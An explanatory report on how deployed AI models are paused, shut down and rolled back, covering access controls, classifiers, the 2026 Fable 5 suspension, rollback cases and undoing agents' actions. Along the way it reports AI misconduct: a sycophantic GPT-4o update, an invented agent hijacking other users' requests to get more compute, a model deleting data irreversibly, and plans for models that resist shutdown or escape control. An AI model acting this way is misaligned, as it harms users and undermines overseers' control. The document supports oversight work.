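# Emergency pause and rollback of deployed AI systems

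## How a deployed AI model can be paused, from slowing it down to shutting it off

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Its core is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is called inference. Most users of the strongest models don't have a copy and instead send requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company operates. A model is deployed when people or programs outside its development team can use it.

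Because a few companies keep control of the servers, the operator can still slow a model down, withdraw some of its abilities or stop it after release. It can do this for one customer or for all of them, and can later switch the model back on. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

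### From the user's question to the agent's tools

A request to Fable 5 comes either from a person using the Claude app or from a company's software using an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Both kinds of request arrive under an account, and the account is the first place to stop them. The developer can close the account or cap how much it can send. A business that has built its own product on the model can do the same to its customers, whose names the developer may not know.

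In an emergency, the route customers use to reach a model determines whose engineers have to act. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing arm, offered two routes. Customers could use Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, or Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's own service for renting models, which keeps their data inside Amazon's infrastructure.

The request then goes through safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that detect forbidden requests and harmful outputs. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a block even when the user's own message would not. A block can also come partway through an answer. When a classifier fires, the Claude app reruns the request on a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line and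 labels the answer to show the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation halts instead. This is in effect a pause that lasts one request, with a fallback model (an older or weaker model that takes over when someone restricts another) already in place.

The servers behind the classifiers hold the weights and run inference. Strong AI systems run across many machines at once, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported. Anthropic controls access directly on its own platform but not on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns, and developers cannot access those accounts, their logs or customers' prompts. So on June 12 Anthropic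 had to ask Amazon to withdraw both models for all users in all regions. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried Amazon's notice of the request, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page from an outage-tracking service, logged the same notice against Bedrock in Northern Virginia.

The same separation limits what the developer can notice. Some developers require human review of content as a condition of access to their models, but AWS's *Data retention* describes a review setting under which Amazon's own staff do the reviewing and share nothing with the developer, so the people who know the model best don't see the traffic. New safeguards also reach some platforms later than others. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 6, its own apps got the new version first, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were to get it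 later.

Many requests to AI models now lead to actions, which are carried out by agents. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It reads a file, runs a program or sends a message, takes in the result and moves on to the next step. The business customer often owns the tools and issues the passwords and keys the agent needs, so the customer can also stop the agent by withdrawing that access. Axios describes one commercial version, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the agent's credentials, while the model keeps serving everyone else.

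Governments do not operate these controls themselves, so a government's order can be only as precise as the controls the companies already have. On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and the companies carried out the order. The letter concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the practical effect as a global kill switch. Under legislation now before Congress, the company would still carry out any order, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

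### What counts as a pause

A pause is a reversible restriction on a model's use, ranging from slowing the model down to suspending it entirely. A shutdown stops all inference of a model, with no set date of return. The same stop can be both. When Fable 5 was stopped on June 12, nobody could say when it would come back, so the stop was a shutdown. Anthropic kept the model and the government later lifted the controls, so it turned out to be a 19-day pause as well. Deleting the last copy of a model is not a pause, because it can't be reversed.

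Politicians and campaigners use the same words for a halt in AI development. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should pause. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, spoke to a Canadian parliamentary committee about building an "off-switch". He meant the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strenuous restrictions on pushing the frontier of AI, if governments ever want to (openparliament.ca). A halt in development could leave every existing chatbot running, while pausing a deployed model stops the chatbot but not the laboratory's development work.

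Anthropic reached for a different comparison in June. It believed that the government had acted on a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it objected that a narrow one should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model". The analogy is loose. A car maker that recalls a car has to find the owners, who can keep driving until they bring it in. With a hosted model there is nothing to bring in. Every user loses it within hours, the careful along with the reckless, and the operator can give it back almost as fast. (Weights that outsiders have downloaded or stolen are more like the cars.)

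Unlike a permanent ban, which follows a final judgment that a model should not be in use, a pause gives people time to decide whether it should be.

### The five kinds of restriction

Much of the vocabulary for these measures comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper applies incident response, a practice from cybersecurity, to AI models that prove dangerous after release. It describes five kinds of "deployment corrections" that a developer can combine. Much of the list draws on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also uses the name, with "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its main section heading. That section lists similar measures in order of severity, from throttling to disabling a capability to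 full shutdown.

The toolbox covers only models that users reach through an interface. For openly released weights, O'Brien and colleagues regard the restrictions as largely unenforceable.

| Restriction | What the developer does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Blocks particular accounts or groups, or admits only those on an approved list | The whole model, for everyone still admitted |
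| By frequency | Caps prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Every capability, at lower volume |
| By capability | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can handle at once, withdraws customisation or limits autonomy | Everything outside the withdrawn capability |
| By use case | Forbids high-stakes applications, cuts off tools such as web browsing, or substitutes a narrower model | The model in the settings that remain open |
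| Full shutdown | Pulls the model from the market, cuts the power to its servers or destroys it | Other models, unless the developer withdraws those too |

Restricting access by user was routine by 2026. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of existing customers. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The June directive was also a restriction by user on paper, but it became a shutdown because Anthropic could not sort its users by the relevant attribute. O'Brien and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2023, noting that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but the people who use those customers' apps are harder to tell apart. Sorting them requires identity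 checks and data-sharing set up in advance.

The paper illustrates frequency limits with an invented case. A company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without a break, and journalists soon find them working in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, while others are stealing US chip designs. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers already on an approved list, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap some months later, after finding the culprits and tightening its other controls. A similar cap applied in reality when Fable 5 returned in July, though apparently not for safety reasons. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that subscribers could spend up to 50% of their weekly usage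 limits on it through July 7. Caps suit harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, but do little against harms that require only one good answer from the model.

A developer restricts the capability to prevent that sort of harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it feared someone would use the model to develop a weapon, but still let it write software and draft contracts. The block caused many false alarms. An update in August cut the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which implies that most of the earlier blocks were on questions the company now considers safe to answer. A filter of this kind also leaves the dangerous ability in the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that some forms of retraining do too, because they steer a model away from dangerous outputs without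 removing what it can do.

Use-case restrictions limit what customers can do with a model. A developer might forbid its use in self-driving cars, or cut off its internet access while still letting it answer questions. Forbidding a particular use depends on the developer knowing what its customers use the model for, which it may not know when they access the model through a cloud provider.

Early full shutdowns caused little disruption because little had been built on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. The June 2026 shutdown caused more disruption, although Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. O'Brien and colleagues also classify decommissioning as a full shutdown, up to physically destroying the systems involved. Decommissioning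 is the only measure in their toolbox that falls outside the definition of a pause.

### An agent stopped halfway

The definition is easy to apply to a chatbot, because the user can ask again when the model returns. It is harder to apply to an agent in the middle of a job. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes a model that can work on its own across tasks lasting several days, planning in stages and handing parts of the work to sub-agents. If access ends while such an agent is moving a company's customer records from one database to another, Anthropic can restore access at any time. Until it does, half the records are in each database, and the company's employees may not know which half is where.

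In a milder case in June, running sessions began to fail as Fable 5 went down, while new requests quietly fell back to a weaker model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). The fallback is at least as worrying as the failures. A weaker model that takes over a half-finished plan may carry it out badly, and a customer who hasn't been told of the switch has no reason to check. Anthropic's own apps show a notice when they switch models for a blocked request. In its API, customers have to set up a fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns the code 200 and a stated reason for stopping. In web programming 200 ordinarily means success, so software that checks only the code can mistake a blocked step for a finished one.

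The effect of a pause also depends on which part of the system the operator stops. Stopping inference prevents the agent from taking further steps, but any program it has already started on another machine keeps running, and its passwords still work. Revoking the passwords cuts off the agent's access to the tools that need them, but the model keeps running. If the agent itself is the danger, an operator would want to do both at once and accept the disruption. If the concern is a jailbreak that another user has found, there is no good reason to kill a database job in mid-transfer. The operator could refuse new tasks and let the running ones reach a safe stopping point.

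So the definition holds only for access to the model. Restoring access does not restore the agent's interrupted work, and an order to stop a named model leaves open what should happen to jobs under way.

### When others depend on the model

In September 2026 Senator Rand Paul blocked the fast-tracking of a bill to require an emergency switch in advanced AI models, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The question is a good one, but it is a weak objection to the bill. If a hospital checks prescriptions with a hosted model, the developer and perhaps a cloud company can already switch that model off, and the June order showed that the government can have it switched off without any new law. Such a hospital may lack a plan for a shutdown.

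O'Brien and colleagues accept that in some industries a shutdown may lead to loss of life or significant economic damage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows could break down overnight. In the same article, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller firms to suffer most, since they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and have less money to spread across several.

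The widest stop is not always the safest, mainly because making a model unavailable also causes harm. Once a restriction has contained the danger, cutting off more users only adds to that harm. A wide stop can also hinder the repair. The June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff from the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In the next emergency, a developer whose only option is a ruinous shutdown will wait longer before using it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will grow less willing to pull a model as more applications depend on it, and they offer the narrower tools partly so that companies can act on a suspicion with less disruption.

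As a compromise, a company can stop the model for everyone except essential users. This works when the trouble lies in who is using the model, or how much. It fails when the fault is in the model or when an attacker can pass for an approved user, and in those cases stopping the model for everyone is safest. Two more of the paper's invented cases show these failures. In one, an agent looking for extra computing power hijacks requests that customers have sent to other copies of the same model. An automatic limit shuts out all but a short list of essential users, but about 15% of the answers those users get are still unrelated to their questions. An ambulance dispatcher might have done better with no system at all. By five in the morning the night team has concluded that a hack is under way, and it shuts the model down completely without knowing the cause. Only afterwards does it find that the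 model itself was responsible. In the other case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters. That company considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it, because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

An essential service therefore needs a substitute for the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, ordinary software without AI, or human operators. An earlier model is the least disruptive of these, provided it does not share the fault. In the hijacking case, the developer refuses to bring back older versions until it has tested them for the same behaviour. The substitute also has to be good enough at the particular job. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 because that model is less capable, which reduces the weapons risk but also makes it of little use to a pharmacologist. The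 substitute needs spare capacity, since all the first model's users may switch to it at once. It also must not be covered by the same shutdown order. A customer who had kept Mythos 5 as the backup for Fable 5 would have lost both on the same evening.

A backup helps only if someone has connected and tested it in advance. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require backup plans and to protect developers that restrict a model in good faith. They also want exceptions to guarantees of uninterrupted service, so that developers are not contractually pressured to bring back a dangerous model early. They suggest that developers keep a ranked list of customers so they can reach the safety-critical ones first. They doubt that a fallback is the right answer for some uses, such as deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be wiser to limit the model's role from the start.

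## What a rollback restores and what it cannot undo

Rollback means returning a model, its safeguards or the effects of its actions to an earlier state. The developer can replace a faulty model with the previous version, which is the most obvious substitute. It can also keep the model and reverse a change in the software around it, such as the safety classifiers or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. If the model has been working as an agent, someone, often the customer, also has to repair what it did to databases, bank balances and other people's inboxes.

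A company can finish the first two jobs in a day and truthfully announce that it has rolled the model back, even though it has barely started the third.

### Putting an old version back

A version rollback depends on work the developer did before anything went wrong. To run the old version, the developer needs more than a stored copy of its weights. It also needs the software that served the old model, the prompt and classifiers that went with it, and enough free machines to carry the traffic. If the new model occupies those machines, engineers have to take them back while they are still serving customers.

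Next, the operator redirects requests to the old version. Doing this in portions lets engineers see whether it copes before everyone depends on it. They also have to stop the company's own automation from reinstalling the faulty version. On July 25, 2026, a bad configuration update disrupted logins and conversations in ChatGPT, though the model itself was fine. Engineers reversed the update and restored service after about 50 minutes, OpenAI (2026) reported. But a bug kept their block on the faulty configuration from working, and an automated deployment put it back. About an hour and a half later the service failed again, and engineers had to repeat the whole rollback.

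Stored memory is harder to deal with because it survives a change of model. Many assistants keep notes on their users between conversations, and after a rollback the old version reads what the faulty one wrote. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a false memory planted in one ordinary session can take effect much later, and that a deleted record can survive in other records derived from it. The operator could erase everything the assistant has stored since the faulty release, but users would also lose accurate notes. Repairing only the faulty notes requires a record of which version wrote each one. Few systems seem ready for this. Ding and colleagues, who coded 435 works, call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of stored information.

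A rollback can break customers' software, because a business may have rewritten its prompts for the new model or come to rely on a function that the old one lacks. The operator therefore has to test the old version in the current environment and check it for the fault that prompted the rollback, which earlier tests may not have covered. Users also need to know which version they have and when the switch happened, so that they can check the work the faulty version did for them.

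### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI went through most of these steps in public in April 2025. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

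OpenAI watched early usage of the ChatGPT update for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all ChatGPT users were on the older model by late Tuesday.

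The ChatGPT update was fully in place for about three days before the rollback started, and the rollback took one more. Most of the delay was the time OpenAI took to notice the problem, and it could have noticed sooner. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead, and later called that the wrong decision. It also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

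Other rollbacks may take more or less time than the 24 hours OpenAI needed. OpenAI was returning to a version it had replaced only days before, and flattery is a harm that allows a careful changeover. A developer facing something worse could move faster by accepting an unstable service. Going back a year would probably take longer. The prompt change is more encouraging because it provided an interim fix within hours, while the rollback was still under way, though this works only for faults that instructions can suppress.

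The best-documented reversals of 2026 involved settings. That spring, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and fixed it on April 10. On April 16 it told the model to keep its answers short, and withdrew the instruction on April 20, when one test in a wider set showed a 3% drop.

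None of these repairs changed the model's weights. If Anthropic had gone back to an older model instead, it would probably have kept all three faults, because they were in the software around the model. Engineers could easily reverse each change once they had found it, but finding it was slow because the changes affected different users and started on different dates, and the company's own staff could not at first reproduce the complaints. Giving officials emergency power to order a rollback would not shorten that search.

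### A quick withdrawal and a slow recovery

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent out a routine update that specified suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. The update required 21 pieces of information, but the program on the computer supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program tried to read the missing item from memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update at 05:27. This was a quick withdrawal, 78 minutes after the release.

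CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in a little over an hour, which helped the computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Some crashed machines recovered after one or more restarts, which gave them a chance to download the corrected file, but others stayed down until someone repaired them. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), a CrowdStrike executive told a House subcommittee that repairs began by hand and that the company introduced automated techniques only on July 22. Repairs took more than ten days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of the affected software was back online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29.

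A hosted AI model avoids part of this problem, because the operator can replace it for everyone at once. But a model acting as an agent can make mistakes on other people's machines. If a faulty agent has rewritten the network settings of a thousand businesses, those businesses, like CrowdStrike's customers, will still have broken systems after the developer restores last month's model.

CrowdStrike already let customers run its main program one or two versions behind the latest, but detection updates still went to everyone, so cautious customers had no protection from the update. A business that insists on a fixed model version could be exposed in the same way if the developer keeps changing the classifiers around it. CrowdStrike has since released detection updates in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to wider groups, and rolls them back if problems appear. When the damage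 persists after a fault is withdrawn, limiting how many people receive the fault does more good than withdrawing it a few minutes sooner.

### Knight Capital's rollback made things worse

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in one morning, partly because of its own attempt at a repair. The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

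In late July 2012, Knight installed new trading code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted from the servers. When the market opened on August 1, the signal started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg was meant to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop in 2005 without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

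Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left Power Peg on those servers too, and incoming orders activated it. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

A rollback assumes that the latest change caused the fault and that the earlier state was safe. Both assumptions were false at Knight, though most people would have tried removing the new code when something broke after it went in. Disconnecting from the market would have required neither assumption. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the case is a strong argument for pausing first and rolling back later. The same applies to a model that starts to misbehave on the day of an update. The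 update is the obvious explanation, but a new attack, a changed tool or an existing fault could look the same for the first hour.

### Undoing an agent's actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. The first is only data, so an operator can always cut it back to an earlier point. Whether the changes can follow depends on the actions that produced them. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when the agent renames a file and someone gives it back its old name. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action can bring matters to an acceptable state, as a refund does after a wrong charge. For an irreversible action there is no such remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost. (Actions that only read information need no undoing.)

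Far fewer actions are reversible than one might think. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or program doing the repair already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 outside the safest class, 115 fell into the least recoverable of the five classes. A later review of 150 tools, including all 31 first rated exactly restorable, left only two in that class. The figures are rough, because the reviewer was one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, but 67 revisions moved tools towards less recoverable and only six towards more.

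Their experiments show that restoring a backup can erase legitimate work. They changed a file as an agent would, let a later writer add to it, and then restored the saved copy, which removed the later writer's work. Another method, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, preserved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and stopped for a decision when they overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent arrived, so a check against that earlier state would not have revealed the loss.

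Much recent research concerns checkpoints, which are saved states that an agent can return to after an error. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context together with the files and programs around it, and lets the agent keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This suits a programming job inside a closed test environment. When the agent can act on outside systems, restoring a checkpoint can do harm, because the agent has no memory of what it did after the checkpoint was saved and may repeat it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews work that demonstrated double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding in this way. One remedy is to keep a log, outside the agent's memory, of every effect it has already had outside the system.

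For actions without an inverse, researchers have borrowed the saga from databases. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with a compensating step that undoes its side effects. *SagaLLM* (2025) adds a map of which steps depend on which, so that repairs can take those dependencies into account. But a compensating step is also an action. It needs permission and can fail, and it may not reverse every consequence, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. The need for permission conflicts with the pause, because revoking an agent's passwords stops it from doing further harm but also removes the access that an automatic undo would have used.

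### One morning's work

Suppose a retailer's agent is correcting bills. Between 9 and 10 a.m. it changes 1,000 rows in the customer database, makes 3 payments and sends 40 emails. At noon an employee notices that the agent has been using the wrong price list. The company stops the agent, revokes its passwords and saves its logs.

The database has a backup from nine o'clock, but restoring it would wipe out the updates staff have made by hand since ten to 60 of the rows the agent changed. The company instead compares each row's current value with the value the agent wrote. It restores the 940 rows that nobody has touched since and gives the other 60 to a person. If another agent has used the wrong figures to order stock, someone also has to trace those orders. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists such interleaved actions among the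 open problems of compensation.

Someone has to ask the bank which payments went through, because the agent's log may show an error for a payment that succeeded, or nothing at all if the agent was stopped while waiting for a response. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a machine-checked result that the sender's records alone are not enough to safely distinguish a missing transaction from a completed one. Suppose one of three payments is still pending, and the bank cancels it. The other two have arrived, so the company asks for the money back. One recipient returns it, and the other disputes the amount.

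The company cannot unsend the 40 emails, but it can send corrections, preferably after repairing the rows so that the new figures are right. If one of the emails showed a customer somebody else's account details, a correction will not undo the disclosure.

By the end of the afternoon the company has cleanly reversed 941 of the agent's 1,043 actions, or about 90%. That percentage overstates the rollback's success, because the remaining tenth includes the 40 emails and two completed payments, which are what people outside the company will remember. If an engineer now restarts the agent from its nine o'clock checkpoint without a log of the emails and payments already sent, it may send them again.

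The company would have done better to hold back the emails and payments. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent make recoverable changes as it goes, but queues external effects and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. With such a queue, and a check that caught the wrong price list, the retailer would have had only its own database to repair. Holding actions back does add delay and require supervision. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs against their own approval rule and found that it would have interrupted a person about 1.6 times per run. That seems a small burden for payments but a rather heavy one for an agent that sends routine emails all day.

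Deletion also belongs behind such a barrier, at least where no copy of the data exists. In July 2026 two users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted data on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. OpenAI's documentation for the model describes a comparable case. Changing the model afterward would not restore such data.

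### When the old version is the wrong refuge

A rollback, unlike a pause, leaves users with a working model, but that model may be unsafe. If the old version has the same flaw, a pause is the better choice. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored may have had this problem. Engadget reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, but OpenAI's accounts describe withdrawing only the latest one. The company called the restored version more balanced, which does not rule out some remaining sycophancy. A milder form of flattery is tolerable, but a milder readiness to help with a biological weapon would not be.

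According to OpenAI, each GPT-4o update came from further training on top of a base model. Rolling back to the previous update should therefore remove a flaw introduced in the latest round of training, but not one already in the base model. The developer may not know where the flaw originated until it has tested several versions, and until then a pause is the only measure that does not depend on knowing.

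A rollback may also bring back outdated defences. Attackers have had months to study the old version, and a jailbreak that the developer has since blocked may work again. The sensible fix is to run the current classifiers with the old model, but nobody has run that combination before, so it needs its own tests. The old model will usually be less capable too, including at defensive work such as finding bugs. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the code change that introduced the Claude Code memory bug, along with the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

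Sometimes there is no old version to return to. Anthropic could send Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 because it was still running that model for other customers. Developers retire models to free computing power, usually without considering whether they might need them in an emergency. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it stopped letting users choose GPT-4o. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports that users protested and that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Altman would not say how long it would stay available, only that the company would watch usage, which is a poor guide to which models to keep for emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for moving users to an earlier version, but that is of little use if the developer has no earlier version in working order.

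Anthropic pledged in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge prevents the permanent loss of a model, but it does not commit the company to keeping old models in service or to bringing one back within any particular time. The company also has to guard the stored weights against theft for as long as it keeps them. A narrower promise would be more useful in an emergency. The company would keep one recent predecessor running, with current safeguards and enough machines to take over the traffic, and would rehearse the switch.

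## The case for building on developers' own operating controls

A developer can restrict its own model without anyone's permission. Suppose the developer learns at two in the morning that customers' agents are breaking into other companies' networks. The staff on duty can revoke access for the accounts involved and make the safety classifiers stricter. If the break-ins continue, they can disable web browsing for everyone or switch all traffic to the previous version of the model. These are operating controls, which are restrictions the company already uses in its daily work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists similar measures, such as user verification and tiered access, among the ways to limit what people can do with a model.

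Lawmakers could build emergency rules on the controls developers already use. Developers would have to plan how to use them in an emergency and report serious incidents, but no official would gain a new power to shut a model off. Several laws already work roughly this way. These laws can only be as good as the companies' plans, and the published plans contain little detail.

### What developers promise in public

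OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules for frontier AI. The incident process it describes starts with a warning, which may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Afterwards OpenAI addresses the root causes and works out which authorities it has to tell.

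The section doesn't mention shutdown or rollback, set time limits, or specify who can take a model offline. The internal plan may well cover these points, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether a duty engineer is allowed to withdraw ChatGPT's main model at night without the chief executive's approval.

When OpenAI approves a model under its framework, it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Those conditions would make good triggers for a pause. For models under the EU's AI Act, though, the stated consequence of such a condition arising is a new risk assessment and, where appropriate, an updated report. That assessment could lead to a pause, since OpenAI says it does not deploy models whose remaining risk is too high, but the framework does not specify whether the model stays in service during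 the assessment.

Other developers' promises mostly concern an earlier stage, when a model is being tested. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine, including Microsoft and Amazon, set conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities from low to critical and uses the rating to decide on safeguards and release. Amazon promises safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Both policies depend on test results, but a model already in use may have passed all its tests and still cause trouble because of a new jailbreak or a behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

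In September 2026, Microsoft also published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training. The shutdown rule matters if a model might resist being stopped, but it helps only after somebody has decided to stop the model.

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, looked for plans to contain a model that tries to escape human control. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), it graded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on six practices, such as suspending work after a rise in flagged behaviour. It used only public material, so a company with an excellent private plan could do badly. OpenAI came top with 3 out of 5, mainly because it had suspended work after real incidents and explained what had to happen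 before a restart, but Guidelight found no formal public plan for the next incident. Anthropic and Meta came last. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending workloads, limiting distribution or taking the model offline, and that it has used this process.

The vagueness dates back to at least July 2025, when the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that companies' frameworks differed on how to escalate a warning. A year later, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found that the big developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked "clear decision authority".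 The RAND report recommends well-defined escalation protocols and regular exercises. Exercises would quickly show whether people know who is in charge.

### Laws that rely on the company's plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The duty to comply makes the company's promises legally binding. If its framework says it will suspend a model after a certain kind of incident, it breaks the law by leaving the model running. California therefore has a binding rule on pauses for any company that has promised to pause, even though the state didn't write one.

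Companies have good reason not to publish specific commitments about stopping a model. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that a lawyer told TechCrunch a very specific promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. SB 53 gives companies another reason, because a vague framework is easier to comply with. If the law holds them to whatever they publish about stopping a model, they will tend to publish phrases like "if necessary". A legislature could require the framework to say who may stop a model, on what signs and how quickly. That would give officials definite commitments to enforce, though still no power to shut a model down themselves.

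Other duties concern reporting. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare several of them:

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents | Signed December 2025, due to start in January 2027 |
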